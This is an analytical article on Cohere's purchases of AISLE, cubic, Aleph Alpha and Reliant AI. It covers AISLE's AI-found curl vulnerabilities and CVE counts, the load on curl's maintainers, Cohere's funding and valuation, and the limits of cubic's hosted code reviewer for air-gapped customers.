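Cohere Cyber starts with several AISLE products. One is a one-time audit of a customer's code, available in the cloud, on the customer's own servers or on an air-gapped network. Another is a "firewall" for software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download. AISLE says that on 21 October it detected password-stealing code in a new version of LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to AI models, three minutes after its release.

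Cohere also wants AISLE's technology to improve the monitoring of AI agents and the protection of sensitive data. But AISLE's record is mostly in finding flaws in code, so it is weak evidence that the team will do equally well at those tasks.

### How AISLE finds and confirms a flaw

Cohere says AISLE's system combines general AI models, specialised security knowledge, large-scale code analysis, strict validation and automated repair. AISLE calls it a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents divide the work. Neither description gives much technical detail, but a flaw that AISLE found in curl shows what the work involves.

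curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and much else rely on it, and its developers estimate that there are 30 billion installations. One of its jobs is to handle cookies, small pieces of data that a website asks a program to store and send back on later visits. A site can ask for its cookie to go to related addresses too, so that `shop.co.uk` and `help.shop.co.uk` recognise the same customer. But no site should be able to set a cookie for everything that ends in `co.uk`, because unrelated organisations share that ending.

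curl can check cookies against a public list of such endings. According to curl's *vuln 8.0.1*, a file of security records, the check failed when the site setting the cookie was itself at an address on the list. If `co.uk` set a cookie for `co.uk`, curl could later send that cookie to `attacker.co.uk`.

To detect a flaw like this, a system has to read the code that stores cookies together with the code that sends them, and find a case the check does not cover. It can then confirm the suspected flaw by setting up two test sites, letting the first set a cookie, and seeing whether curl sends that cookie to the second. A repair would limit the cookie to the exact address that set it. The system then has to repeat the test and make sure ordinary cookies still work.

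The confirmation step matters most to the people who receive the report, because an AI model can convincingly describe a flaw that does not exist. A test that makes curl send the cookie to the wrong site is hard to dispute. In October AISLE added a feature for proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw, and another for proving that code handles memory safely.

### What a CVE counts

The cookie flaw is CVE-2026-82209. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. It contains the year and a serial number, and it lets programmers, security companies and customers confirm they are discussing the same flaw. A security advisory usually accompanies it, explaining which versions are affected and how to fix the flaw.

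Only authorised organisations can assign CVE numbers. The curl project assigns them for flaws in its own code, after its maintainers decide that a report describes a real vulnerability. A CVE for curl is therefore good evidence that someone outside AISLE agreed with the finding. According to Brejlová, AISLE has recently gained the right to assign numbers too, so a CVE for other software is not always such good evidence. Cohere says that the maintainers of the affected software independently review AISLE's findings.

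CVE counts are also a poor measure of danger, because a trivial flaw and a disastrous one each count as one. curl rates its vulnerabilities low, medium, high or critical, and it rated the cookie flaw low. Few programs have any reason to visit `co.uk` itself.

### AISLE's record

Cohere credits AISLE with finding more than 500 CVEs across more than 100 codebases in its first year after going public. They include all 12 vulnerabilities in the January security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

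The total is hard to confirm. A copy of AISLE's public list of discoveries has 381 CVEs in 105 projects, with entries as recent as 4 September. In the following weeks AISLE announced 16 in the network analysis tool Wireshark and 18 in curl. Even if none were already on the list, the total would be only 415. The rest may be flaws that the affected projects had not yet made public in September, or the list may have been out of date. The number of projects matches Cohere's claim.

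About half of the 381 were rated high or critical severity. In August, for example, AISLE announced six such flaws in the video software FFmpeg, one of which was 19 years old. The curl findings that AISLE publicises most are less serious.

curl is the easiest project to check, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about each release in detail. The table compares his totals with the number that AISLE or Cohere attributes to AISLE.

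| curl release | Date in 2026 | CVEs in the release | Found by AISLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 | 6 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 10 | 6 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 22 expected a week earlier | 18 |

The June total of 18 was a record for a single curl release, according to Stenberg's *Release presentation*, and AISLE claimed six of them. Stenberg confirmed ten advisories for September in his notice to curl's users. AISLE put its total for curl at 17 by that month, which fits the two sets of six and an earlier set of five.

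The October figure is less certain. In a press release published the day after curl 8.23.0, Cohere credited AISLE with 18 of the 24 CVEs in curl's latest release. But a week before 8.23.0 came out, Stenberg had announced that it would fix 22 vulnerabilities. The press release links to an AISLE post whose URL describes a single audit that produced 24 CVEs, of which 18 "ship today". The six flaws fixed in September, which AISLE had reported only days before that month's release, would account for the other six. The most likely explanation is that Cohere confused the total from AISLE's audit with the total in the curl release.

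If so, the mistake slightly understates AISLE's share of the flaws, which would be 82% (18 of 22) rather than 75% (18 of 24). The 18 is still AISLE's own count, and Stenberg does not say in his posts about the release how many of the flaws AISLE found.

Stenberg says the most serious curl flaw was found by Luna Tong of Anthropic, who reported it on 15 September using OSS Scanner, the company's new service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. When curl uploaded a file, a malicious server could make it keep using memory it had already freed. In the worst case, the attacker could then run code on the victim's computer. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely, but he rated the flaw's severity as high and brought the release forward by two weeks. A count of CVEs would credit Anthropic with one for this flaw and AISLE with 18 for less serious ones.

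### Comparisons with OpenAI and Anthropic

AISLE's best-known comparison also comes from curl. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model could find no more flaws and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then examined the code and sent 29 reports within days. Six became CVEs in the September release, all rated low severity. Fort (2026) summed up the result as "six to zero" in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

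This test was fairer than most vendors' comparisons in one respect, because AISLE could not choose an easy set of flaws or judge its own reports. Stenberg had published the other tools' results before AISLE produced its own, and curl's maintainers decided which reports were valid. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same pattern in Linux.

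It shows that AISLE could find real flaws in curl after the other two tools, as curl had used them, had stopped finding any. Mythos had found a low-severity vulnerability earlier in the year. Because AISLE examined the code last, it was credited only with flaws the others had missed, and flaws that both it and a competitor would have found don't appear in any tool's score. A proper comparison would require running all three on the same version of curl, with similar time and computing power, and counting everything each one found.

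Later events at curl show how much the order matters. After AISLE's August reports, Anthropic's scanner found the high-severity memory flaw. On 5 November it delivered 45 more reports, of which curl's maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Someone counting from September could write a headline about what Anthropic found after AISLE. That comparison would also be unfair, because curl makes about 11 changes a day and some of those flaws may have been in code added after August.

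A larger share of AISLE's reports seems to have proved to be vulnerabilities. If its audit produced 24 CVEs from the 29 reports, the share was 83%, compared with 11% of Anthropic's 45. AISLE says that curl's maintainers ruled only one of its reports a false positive. But curl became stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability between the two batches, so some of AISLE's 24 might have counted as ordinary bugs in November.

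Fort sees the result as support for what he calls "System over Model", the idea that a specialised system can matter more than having the best AI model. He does not name the models that AISLE used, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the system. Cohere now owns the system and also trains its own models. As with cubic, replacing a competitor's model with one of Cohere's could change the results.

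### When finding outruns fixing

When a tool reports a real flaw, a maintainer has to understand the report, decide how serious the flaw is, write or check a repair, test it and publish a new version. Everyone who uses the software then has to install that version. Because of AI, finding a flaw now takes much less work than the steps that follow.

According to Stenberg, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. He reports that hundreds of vulnerability reports had arrived within a few months, all produced with some help from AI. Invented flaws, once the main complaint about such reports, had almost disappeared since the spring, and the problem now is too many good reports. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports for all of July so that they could rest, and in October Stenberg described them as overloaded and struggling.

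Of Anthropic's 45 reports in November, five described vulnerabilities, 36 described ordinary bugs, three described nothing wrong, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about the scan. Many of the reports included a suggested repair, and a few of those were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to spend time working through a long report and writing the fix.

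Many of the problems AI finds are also ones no user has encountered. Stenberg describes reports based on strange combinations of settings that real programs are unlikely to use. The project cannot simply ignore them, because someone else can assign a CVE to a genuine vulnerability if the project refuses to.

On 26 October, curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, hoping that more volunteers would help assess and fix them. High-severity and critical vulnerabilities stay private until the fix is ready. Stenberg accepts that public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before most people have the fix.

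AISLE responds to this problem by supplying fixes along with its findings. It argues that a useful system must also sort flaws by importance, fix them and check the fixes "at machine speed". The curl project has used AISLE since February 2026 to find flaws and propose fixes.

A good proposed fix saves work. Stenberg encourages people who report a flaw to include one, because even an imperfect fix helps the developers understand the problem. But the maintainers still have to do their part. Curl's records credit Fort with finding the cookie flaw and Stenberg with developing the fix. AISLE may have suggested a fix that Stenberg then rewrote, but someone at curl still had to take responsibility for the code that went to billions of devices.

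Counting the repairs that maintainers accept with few changes would therefore test AISLE's answer better than counting CVEs. The answer is also more convincing for Cohere's paying customers than for volunteers. A bank that orders an audit of its software has employees who can test and install the repairs, and it can choose how many reports to receive at once. An open-source project often gets the reports whether or not anyone is free to deal with them.

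### One flaw before and after release

The two products would encounter the same flaw at different times. A programmer might open a pull request containing the line that lets an attacker type database commands into the online shop's discount box. If cubic comments on the line, the programmer can rewrite it before merging, so the flawed version never reaches the website.

If cubic misses the line, or the shop merged it before installing cubic, an attacker may find it first. An AISLE audit could trace the customer's text from the discount box to the database, send a harmless command to a test copy of the shop to confirm that the database runs it, and propose a corrected line. The fix might be the same one the programmer would have made in the pull request, but the shop now also has to update its live website quickly and search its records for signs that someone has already stolen data.

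The flaw would not normally get a CVE because only this shop runs the code. If the shop had published its checkout code for others to use, it would need to issue an advisory, and every other shop using the code would have to install the update.

The products overlap in the code they check. cubic's codebase scans also search old code, and the curl project uses AISLE to check new releases for new vulnerabilities. On 9 November AISLE announced a connection that lets AI coding assistants use its security tools while a programmer is working. The products differ more in what they look for. cubic is also meant to catch serious bugs that an attacker couldn't exploit, such as a renamed field that leaves a blank price on the checkout page.

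Cohere appears to have announced no technical link between AISLE and cubic. Its November post describes both as additions to the same platform, and Scott describes separate roles for the two teams. A simple link would be to turn each flaw that AISLE finds in released code into a rule that cubic applies to new pull requests. A company that uses both products could already do this manually by writing each rule as a custom agent in cubic.

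## The Aleph Alpha and Reliant AI deals and the money behind them

Before Cohere bought AISLE and cubic, it had agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and had bought Reliant AI, which makes software for biomedical research. The merger is almost certainly the largest of the four deals. In October Cohere announced that it was raising up to C$7 billion, about three times as much as it had raised since its founding.

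### What Aleph Alpha brought

Aleph Alpha develops small language models for businesses and government agencies, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). A small model usually can't solve problems as hard as a large one, but it needs fewer chips, so a ministry can more easily afford to run it on its own servers. Aleph Alpha also builds tests to check that its models work as expected, and it helps customers put them into everyday use.

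Some of Aleph Alpha's research is close to Cohere's business. In 2025 it released a software library that can double the performance of language models when they answer requests, so in the best case a customer with its own servers could do the same work with half the chips. Aleph Alpha has also published a method for preventing models from inventing facts when they answer from retrieved documents. North answers employees' questions in a similar way, so the method might make it more reliable.

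Admirers had called Aleph Alpha Germany's answer to OpenAI, but by April 2026 it had stopped competing to build large language models, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had stepped down as chief executive a few months earlier. Aleph Alpha had raised about $126 million in venture capital, compared with Cohere's $1.6 billion. Cohere was therefore gaining researchers, customers and a base in Germany, but probably not a model more powerful than its own.

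The customers may be the most valuable part of the Aleph Alpha deal. Sacra describes Aleph Alpha's models as tailored to European organisations that care about transparency and regulatory compliance. Under the April plan, the German government would become an "anchor customer" of the combined company, a large buyer whose orders make other buyers more confident.

### From the April plan to the September agreement

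Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan in Berlin on 24 April 2026, and the digital ministers of Canada and Germany attended. Cohere's shareholders would own about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* reported that the company would keep Cohere's name, with Aidan Gomez as chief executive.

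Cohere and Aleph Alpha publicly called the deal a merger. But a source familiar with it told BetaKit that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). The ownership split supports the source's description.

On 16 September the companies signed a definitive agreement, but the deal still needed final approval from regulators. In its post about the signing, Cohere said the merger would increase its staff to more than 1,000. The combined company plans to have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and to keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre.

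Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, will become Cohere's chief operating officer when the deal closes and will manage its operations worldwide. Samuel Weinbach, an Aleph Alpha co-founder, will become chief research officer. He will lead research at a company that still trains large language models, which Aleph Alpha stopped building. The two appointments give Aleph Alpha's people more influence than a 10% shareholding would suggest.

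### What the $20 billion figure measures

Headlines called the merger a $20 billion deal, but that is the reported value of the whole combined company. Both Handelsblatt and the Financial Times reported it in April. With the planned ownership split, it works out as follows:

```
Aleph Alpha's shareholders: 10% × $20 billion = $2 billion
Cohere's shareholders:      90% × $20 billion = $18 billion
```

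Investors had valued Cohere at $7 billion in September 2025, so the April figure implies that Cohere's part was worth more than two and a half times as much seven months later. Deutscher takes the increase as a sign that investors expect the merger to create significant opportunities for growth. Some of the increase may reflect higher sales, because Cohere's annual recurring revenue had nearly quadrupled during 2025.

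The split also suggests that Cohere is paying mostly with its own shares. That preserves its cash, but Aleph Alpha's owners receive $2 billion only if the valuation is right. If the combined company were worth $10 billion, their stake would be worth $1 billion.

Both companies are private, so there is no public share price to check the valuation against. Schwarz Group, a German retail conglomerate, also had mixed incentives, because it already owned part of Aleph Alpha when it agreed to lead Cohere's next funding round. A new investor normally wants a low price, but a high price protects the value of the shares that Schwarz will receive for its stake in Aleph Alpha. Its willingness to invest is therefore weaker evidence of Cohere's value than an unconnected investor's would be.

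### Has the merger closed?

The Aleph Alpha merger had probably not closed by mid-November, and neither company appears to have announced its completion by early December. In its post about cubic, Cohere counted four completed deals, which is the main evidence that the merger had closed. But the post's link for Aleph Alpha leads to the September announcement, in which Cohere said the deal still needed approval.

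On 29 October, Cohere was still in the final steps of acquiring Aleph Alpha, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026). Scott described the deal similarly on 13 November, but he linked to BetaKit's September article, so he may not have had newer information.

The staff numbers also suggest that the deal had not yet closed. Scott put Cohere's workforce at more than 800, while Cohere expected to have more than 1,000 people with Aleph Alpha. Scott's figure probably leaves out Aleph Alpha's employees, unless it was out of date.

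It would also be odd for Cohere to celebrate completing the AISLE deal and say nothing specific about completing a much larger one. The simplest explanation is that Cohere counted a signed agreement as a completed transaction. Scheer becomes chief operating officer only when the deal closes, so Scheer's start in that role would be good evidence that it has closed. In September the companies expected to close the deal before the end of the year.

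Until then, Aleph Alpha remains a separate company. Merging companies generally can't combine operations until competition authorities approve the deal, so Cohere can't yet treat Aleph Alpha's engineers as its own.

### Reliant AI and North for Pharma

In May 2026, Cohere bought Reliant AI, a startup with about 30 employees and offices in Montréal and Berlin. Reliant brought biomedical data and software that helps people find and compare results in scientific papers.

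A drug company planning a trial of an asthma treatment, for example, needs to know which doses earlier trials used, how many patients took part and what side effects they had. Employees might have to read hundreds of papers and copy the figures into a table. An AI system can find the papers, extract the figures and link each entry to its source passage so that a person can check it. A general-purpose assistant can do some of this, but it may confuse two ways of measuring the same result or miss a trial, which could be one that found a dangerous side effect.

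Cohere planned to use Reliant's technology in North for Pharma, a version of its workplace platform for drug companies. These companies need to search their own unpublished trial reports as well as published papers, and they may be unwilling to send those reports to an outside service. A version of North that runs on a company's own servers could search both.

North for Pharma doesn't seem to have launched as a separate product. In November, about six months after the purchase, the menu on Cohere's website listed North, Compass and Model Vault as platforms and life sciences as an industry, but it didn't list North for Pharma. In its post about cubic, Cohere said the Reliant deal had expanded its abilities in biopharma and healthcare, but didn't mention a finished product.

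Cohere could be running a private trial with a few drug companies without listing it on a menu. It may also have added some of Reliant's technology to the ordinary version of North, which recently gained more than 15 features in an update. Six months isn't long for medical research software, since customers need time to test it.

Reliant is still the clearest precedent for cubic, because Cohere named the product it wanted to build. If cubic's technology follows the same path, it could take more than six months to appear in a Cohere product. But programmers already use cubic's reviewer, so Cohere could keep selling it while working on a new version.

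### How much of the C$7 billion Cohere has

On 29 October Cohere announced the initial close of its Series E, its fifth main funding round, which means the first group of investors has completed its agreements and others can join later. Cohere wants to raise up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion). In September the Globe and Mail reported that it was seeking between US$2 billion and US$3 billion.

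The reported valuations look inconsistent because some include the new money and some don't. Bloomberg's figure was $20.5 billion without it, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*. Adding the full round gives Cohere's own figure:

```
US$20.5 billion + US$5 billion = US$25.5 billion ≈ C$35.7 billion
```

The C$35.7 billion valuation therefore depends on how much Cohere ends up raising. If it raised only C$5 billion on the same terms, the total would be about C$33.7 billion. The $20.5 billion is very close to April's figure for Cohere and Aleph Alpha together. It probably includes Aleph Alpha, since Schwarz's April pledge was for a funding round in the combined company.

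Schwarz Group companies lead the round. The other new investors include Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Canadian government, while Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures are returning investors. Only two of the investments have a publicly reported amount.

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Raised before the Series E | About US$1.6 billion | Raised by April 2026 |
| Series E as a whole | Up to C$7 billion | Sought |
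| Initial close | Undisclosed | Committed, with the amount paid so far unknown |
| Schwarz Group's part | €500 million, or about C$800 million | Committed in April |
| Canadian government's part | Up to C$1.6 billion | Committed, to be paid in stages |

Cohere declined to say how much of the C$7 billion investors had committed. Its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the initial close included "most of it", and Scott also wrote that Cohere had secured most of the round. Sacra warns that the target and proposed valuation don't show that Cohere has completed the round. These accounts are compatible, because investors can commit most of the money before Cohere receives it.

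If "most" means more than half, investors have committed over C$3.5 billion. Canada and Schwarz account for at most about C$2.4 billion of that, so other investors must have committed at least C$1.1 billion. There is no public figure for how much Cohere has received.

In April the retailer Schwarz called its contribution a "structured financing commitment", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026). Structured financing can include conditions, staged payments or protection against losses that ordinary shareholders don't get. The terms aren't public, but Schwarz's investment may be safer than buying ordinary shares at the same valuation.

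### Canada's conditions

The government's money depends partly on what Cohere does next. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) sets out these commitments:

- Cohere will create at least 1,000 highly paid technical jobs in Canada by 2030.
- It will commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by the same year.
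- It will remain incorporated in Canada and keep a Canadian headquarters.
- It will invest in Canadian research partnerships and create opportunities for students and recent graduates.
- It will continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The government will pay in stages and receive regular reports on Cohere's progress. It hasn't published the size of each payment or said whether it can withhold one if Cohere falls behind. The headquarters condition allows Cohere to have a second head office in Berlin but would prevent it from moving its only headquarters abroad.

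The computing requirement is slightly larger than the government's investment and would take almost a quarter of the round if it reaches the full C$7 billion. Cohere also plans to spend the money on models for businesses, products for particular industries and expansion abroad. It has already promised a good part of the round to uses other than further acquisitions, though Scott calls the round a war chest for them.

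If Canada invests the full C$1.6 billion in ordinary shares and Cohere completes the round, the government will own about 4.5% of the company. It will share in any gain in Cohere's value but could lose money if the valuation proves too high.

### Cohere's latest revenue

Cohere's annual recurring revenue reached $240 million in 2025, up from $62 million at the end of 2024, Sacra estimates. Deutscher, citing CNBC, gives $240 million as the company's revenue for 2025. The two measures differ, since a fast-growing company's revenue for a year is usually lower than its annual recurring revenue at the end of that year.

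Cohere most recently said that its annual recurring revenue had risen by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, but it gave no dollar amount. If sales grew fairly steadily during 2025, Cohere had between $170 million and $195 million in recurring revenue in September 2025. A 165% increase would bring that to between $450 million and $520 million a year later. The new valuation, not counting the new investment, would then be about 40 to 45 times recurring revenue.

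Cohere's customer count grew much faster than its income, rising twentyfold to 300, but it started at only about 15. If both growth rates are right and cover the same business, the average customer now brings in about 87% less than before. New customers may be starting with small contracts, or Cohere may have changed whom it counts. Either way, the twentyfold increase is a poor measure of how fast its income is growing.

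Some of the money also comes from organisations that do business with Cohere. Bell Canada is a customer, and Bell Ventures is an investor. Schwarz Group is investing while its cloud service, STACKIT, prepares to host Cohere's products. Such partners can bring in sales quickly, but their contracts are weaker evidence of demand than purchases by companies with no stake in Cohere's success.

### Is the expansion worth the money?

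Supporters of the expansion argue that training better models requires expensive chips, and a larger company can spread that cost over more customers. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney argued that the faster Cohere grows, the more businesses and governments can control where their sensitive data goes and who sees it. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment shows that founders don't have to leave Canada to build a company that succeeds around the world. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, describes the stake as a big step towards digital sovereignty.

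The most obvious commercial reason for the Aleph Alpha deal is access to the European market. Riehl calls Cohere and the French company Mistral the only leading AI labs based outside the United States and China, which makes them attractive to customers who don't want a supplier governed by either country. Aleph Alpha gives Cohere German staff and relationships with public bodies that would take it years to build, and STACKIT gives it a European cloud to offer its products on. According to Sacra, private deployments already produce about 85% of Cohere's revenue, so it has experience with buyers who want control over their systems.

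Cohere had a different reason for the smaller purchases. A drug company or security team may choose a supplier for one specialised product and then buy others from it, but building such a product from scratch takes time and expertise. Reliant already had data and software for biomedical research, and cubic had a code reviewer with paying users. Buying small companies for this reason is sensible, but North for Pharma is not yet evidence that Cohere can turn one into a new product.

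The most immediate concern is the work of combining the companies. Cohere had 450 employees and seven offices, according to Futurum Group's *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha*, an analysis of the April plan. It expects to have more than 1,000 after the merger. It would have two headquarters, a research centre in Heidelberg and a cybersecurity centre in Prague, and two executives from the acquired company would run operations and research. People who decide which teams and products to keep will have less time to improve the models.

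Aleph Alpha may also need attention. Futurum Group attributes the merger to "sovereignty & necessity" and contrasts Cohere's fundraising momentum with Aleph Alpha's more complicated history. Cohere has to persuade Aleph Alpha's customers to stay through a second large change, after Aleph Alpha had already replaced its chief executive and abandoned its original plan.

The public has a growing financial interest in the result. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure* lists a C$240 million federal agreement from March 2025 to help Cohere grow and to attract a data centre provider. In September 2025 the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada joined Nexxus Capital Management in committing $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion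 as Capital Flows In* (2025).

Carney said that the government was making its new investment on a "commercial basis", alongside private investors. Their participation is some evidence that the price is reasonable, but not all of them share taxpayers' interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to AI companies and can gain from Cohere's spending even if its shares in Cohere do badly. The government also has aims that a private investor wouldn't share. Its C$1.6 billion comes to C$1.6 million for each promised job, which would be very expensive as a subsidy. That comparison is too harsh, because the government receives shares that it may later sell at a profit. Still, the jobs alone couldn't justify the money, so the public case depends on Cohere's long-term value and the benefits of a domestic AI supplier.

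Cohere is also still much smaller than the companies it wants to challenge. According to Sacra, OpenAI's annual recurring revenue grew from $200 million at the end of 2022 to $2 billion a year later. Cohere's was about $200 million at the end of 2025 and had probably reached only $500 million by September 2026. These figures make it look difficult for the combined company to rival OpenAI and Anthropic, though Weinbach said it could when asked on stage in September.

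Mistral is a closer match for Cohere. In September it announced a €3 billion fundraise at a valuation of €21 billion, or about C$33.7 billion, including the new money. Cohere's valuation would be slightly higher, at C$35.7 billion, if it completes its own round. Both want many of the same European customers, and Mistral can reach them without first merging two companies on different continents.

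## How cubic fits Cohere's sovereign AI platform

According to Scott, Cohere expects cubic to help its engineers write safer code faster, and expects cubic's team to establish a "secure coding vertical" at the company. A vertical is usually a business unit that serves one industry or kind of need, and companies normally set one up to sell something.

Cohere probably intends cubic for both its own staff and its customers. Scott's summary mentions only Cohere's own engineers, but in the subtitle of its announcement, Cohere listed "secure software development" among the new capabilities of its platform, which it sells to other organisations. Cohere doesn't appear to have named a product for those customers, whereas it named North for Pharma when it bought Reliant AI.

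Cohere could benefit a lot from cubic even by using it only internally. Many of Cohere's customers run its software on their own servers, so each of them has to install the fix when a flaw is found after release, whereas a company that runs its product in the cloud can fix a flaw once for everyone. If cubic catches the flaw before release, customers don't have to install a fix.

Cohere doesn't seem to have announced any integration of cubic since 13 November. On 4 December, the menu on Cohere's website still listed no code review product. Three weeks is little time to combine two products, and Cohere's engineers may already use cubic without the company having said so.

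### Where cubic sends code

In October 2026, cubic was a hosted service, so a customer's code passed through at least three other companies: GitHub, cubic, and a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A team on GitHub's cloud service already trusted GitHub with its code, but installing cubic meant trusting the others too.

Sending customers' code to Anthropic and OpenAI fits badly with Cohere's strategy. Scott describes Cohere and Aleph Alpha as building an alternative to American and Chinese AI giants, and names those two companies as examples. A customer that chose Cohere to avoid them would still send them its code by using cubic.

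OpenAI also competes directly with cubic. *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI's service now checks new commits continuously and prepares fixes for people to review. If Cohere's engineers used cubic as it worked in October, Cohere would be sending its own code to two competitors, so it has a reason to change cubic's models even if no customer asks.

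### What cubic's safeguards cover

cubic's *Privacy & security* describes four main protections. Each one deals with a different risk, and none of them keeps code inside the customer's network.

- **Encryption.** cubic encrypts data while it travels and while it sits in storage. This protects against someone who intercepts the traffic or steals a disk. But a language model can't review encrypted code, so the provider's machines have to process it in readable form.
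- **Isolated containers.** Using a new container for each review helps to keep one customer's code away from another's. But the container runs on cubic's side, so the customer still has to trust cubic.
- **Contracts with model providers.** The providers agree not to train their models on customers' code. A promise not to train on code is different from a promise to delete it, and the page gives no limit on how long providers may keep what they receive.
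- **An outside audit.** cubic says it is "SOC 2 Type 1 compliant".

In a SOC 2 Type 1 audit, accountants check whether a company's safeguards are well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 audit, they also test whether the safeguards worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Suppose cubic has a rule that employees lose access to customers' data on the day they leave. A Type 1 auditor would check that the rule exists and that cubic has a process for following it. A Type 2 auditor would also pick some people who left during the period and check when their access ended.

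cubic has made conflicting claims about which audit it passed. In July 2026, cubic's *What AI code review tool is SOC 2 Type II certified?* (2026) presented the product as the answer to its own question, but three months later the documentation still claimed only Type 1. cubic may have passed the longer audit and forgotten to update its documentation, or its marketing may have overstated the result. The company had begun preparing for SOC 2 by April 2025, so it had enough time to complete a Type 2 audit. A prospective customer can settle the matter by asking for the auditor's report, which gives the type and the dates.

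On the same marketing page, cubic promises that it never stores code, while another version of the page says that it wipes source code immediately after analysis. Even if cubic deletes its copy of the repository after each review, it keeps information derived from the code, including its learnings and any wiki it has written. Its documentation also mentions "caching and learning your codebase" in a question about usage limits. A clear explanation of how a bank's payment system works could be nearly as sensitive as the code itself.

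Customers can ask cubic to turn off all its AI features. This would stop cubic from sending code to model providers, but it would also disable the AI code review they pay for.

### A ministry whose code can't leave its network

Suppose a finance ministry keeps its tax software on a GitLab server in its own data centre and forbids sending any of the code outside its network. A programmer opens a pull request that changes how the software calculates late-payment fines.

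cubic can't review the change. It doesn't support GitLab, and even if it did, the notification that starts a review couldn't reach cubic's service. cubic couldn't fetch the diff either, and the models would be out of reach. Stronger encryption or a better audit wouldn't help, because the ministry's rule is about where the code goes.

To serve the ministry, Cohere would have to change at least four things:

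| | cubic in October 2026 | What the ministry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Where the software runs | cubic's hosted service | The ministry's own servers |
| AI models | Models from outside companies | Models that run inside the network |
| Code host | GitHub only | The ministry's GitLab server |
| Updates | cubic changes the service itself | Versions that staff can check and install |

A company that hosts its own software can monitor it and repair it when a review fails. If the software moved to the ministry's network, the ministry's staff would have to do this, perhaps with help from a Cohere engineer with permission to enter the building. cubic's billing would also have to change. cubic says the service charges a saved payment method for extra capacity and updates its list of members from GitHub every day. A network without an internet connection would need a simpler licence, such as a fixed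 annual price.

The ministry would also need enough hardware. cubic's codebase scans use thousands of AI agents in parallel, which is practical when large cloud companies provide the computing power. With a handful of chips in its own data centre, the ministry might have to run the agents in small groups and wait much longer for the results, so ordinary pull request reviews are a more realistic place to start.

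Supporting GitLab would take separate work, because it has its own notifications, permissions and approval rules. Some organisations instead run GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of GitHub that companies host on their own machines. Supporting that might be an easier first step, because it is closer to what cubic already supports.

Updates are a problem for the quality of reviews as well as for security. Inside an air-gapped network, cubic would need local copies of library documentation and of any list of known vulnerabilities it consults. If staff updated these once a month, cubic could miss a vulnerability published the day after the last update. Feedback would also stay inside the network, so cubic's developers wouldn't know which comments the ministry's programmers found useless unless the ministry told them.

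A bank with a less strict rule might allow its code in a private cloud but not in shared services. Cohere could probably serve that bank sooner, because the private cloud could still connect to GitHub and receive updates over the internet. Cohere would still have to move the reviewer into that cloud and choose models that can run there. Cohere's staff know how to install AI systems this way, but cubic's team has built a hosted product and may have much less experience with such installations.

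AISLE could help too, because its Snapshot service runs inside customers' own environments, according to ITOps Times. The AISLE team may already have solved some of the problems cubic would face, such as installing and updating the models.

### Competitors that already run inside

cubic's limits aren't unusual for an AI reviewer. Sonar's *AI Code Review* lists GitLab, Bitbucket and models on the customer's own servers among the things that Sonar's reviewer doesn't support. Google has released a preview of its Gemini reviewer that works with GitHub Enterprise Server, according to Google Cloud. But connecting to a code host on the customer's network doesn't mean that the AI model runs there too. A company could keep its repository in its own data centre and still send each diff to Google.

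GitLab comes closer to what the ministry needs. Its Duo Self-Hosted service lets customers use AI models they run themselves, and has included code review since version 18.3. Customers must buy GitLab's Duo Enterprise add-on to use the service, even for features that come with cheaper plans when GitLab hosts the models. The ministry already stores its code in GitLab, so it might choose this service over waiting for a new version of cubic. Qodo also offers air-gapped installation.

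Cohere would therefore be late to this market. To have an advantage, cubic would have to find more bugs than GitLab's reviewer, but the results that put cubic ahead of its competitors came from its hosted version, which ran on models the ministry couldn't use.

### Could Cohere's own models do the reviewing?

The most obvious replacements are models that Cohere makes. Cohere's *North Mini Code* introduces the company's first open-source model for coding agents. It has 30 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training, and a "mixture of experts" design. Such a model has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so it needs less computing power than an ordinary model of the same size. All of the parts still have to fit in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, that takes:

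```
30 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 60 gigabytes
```

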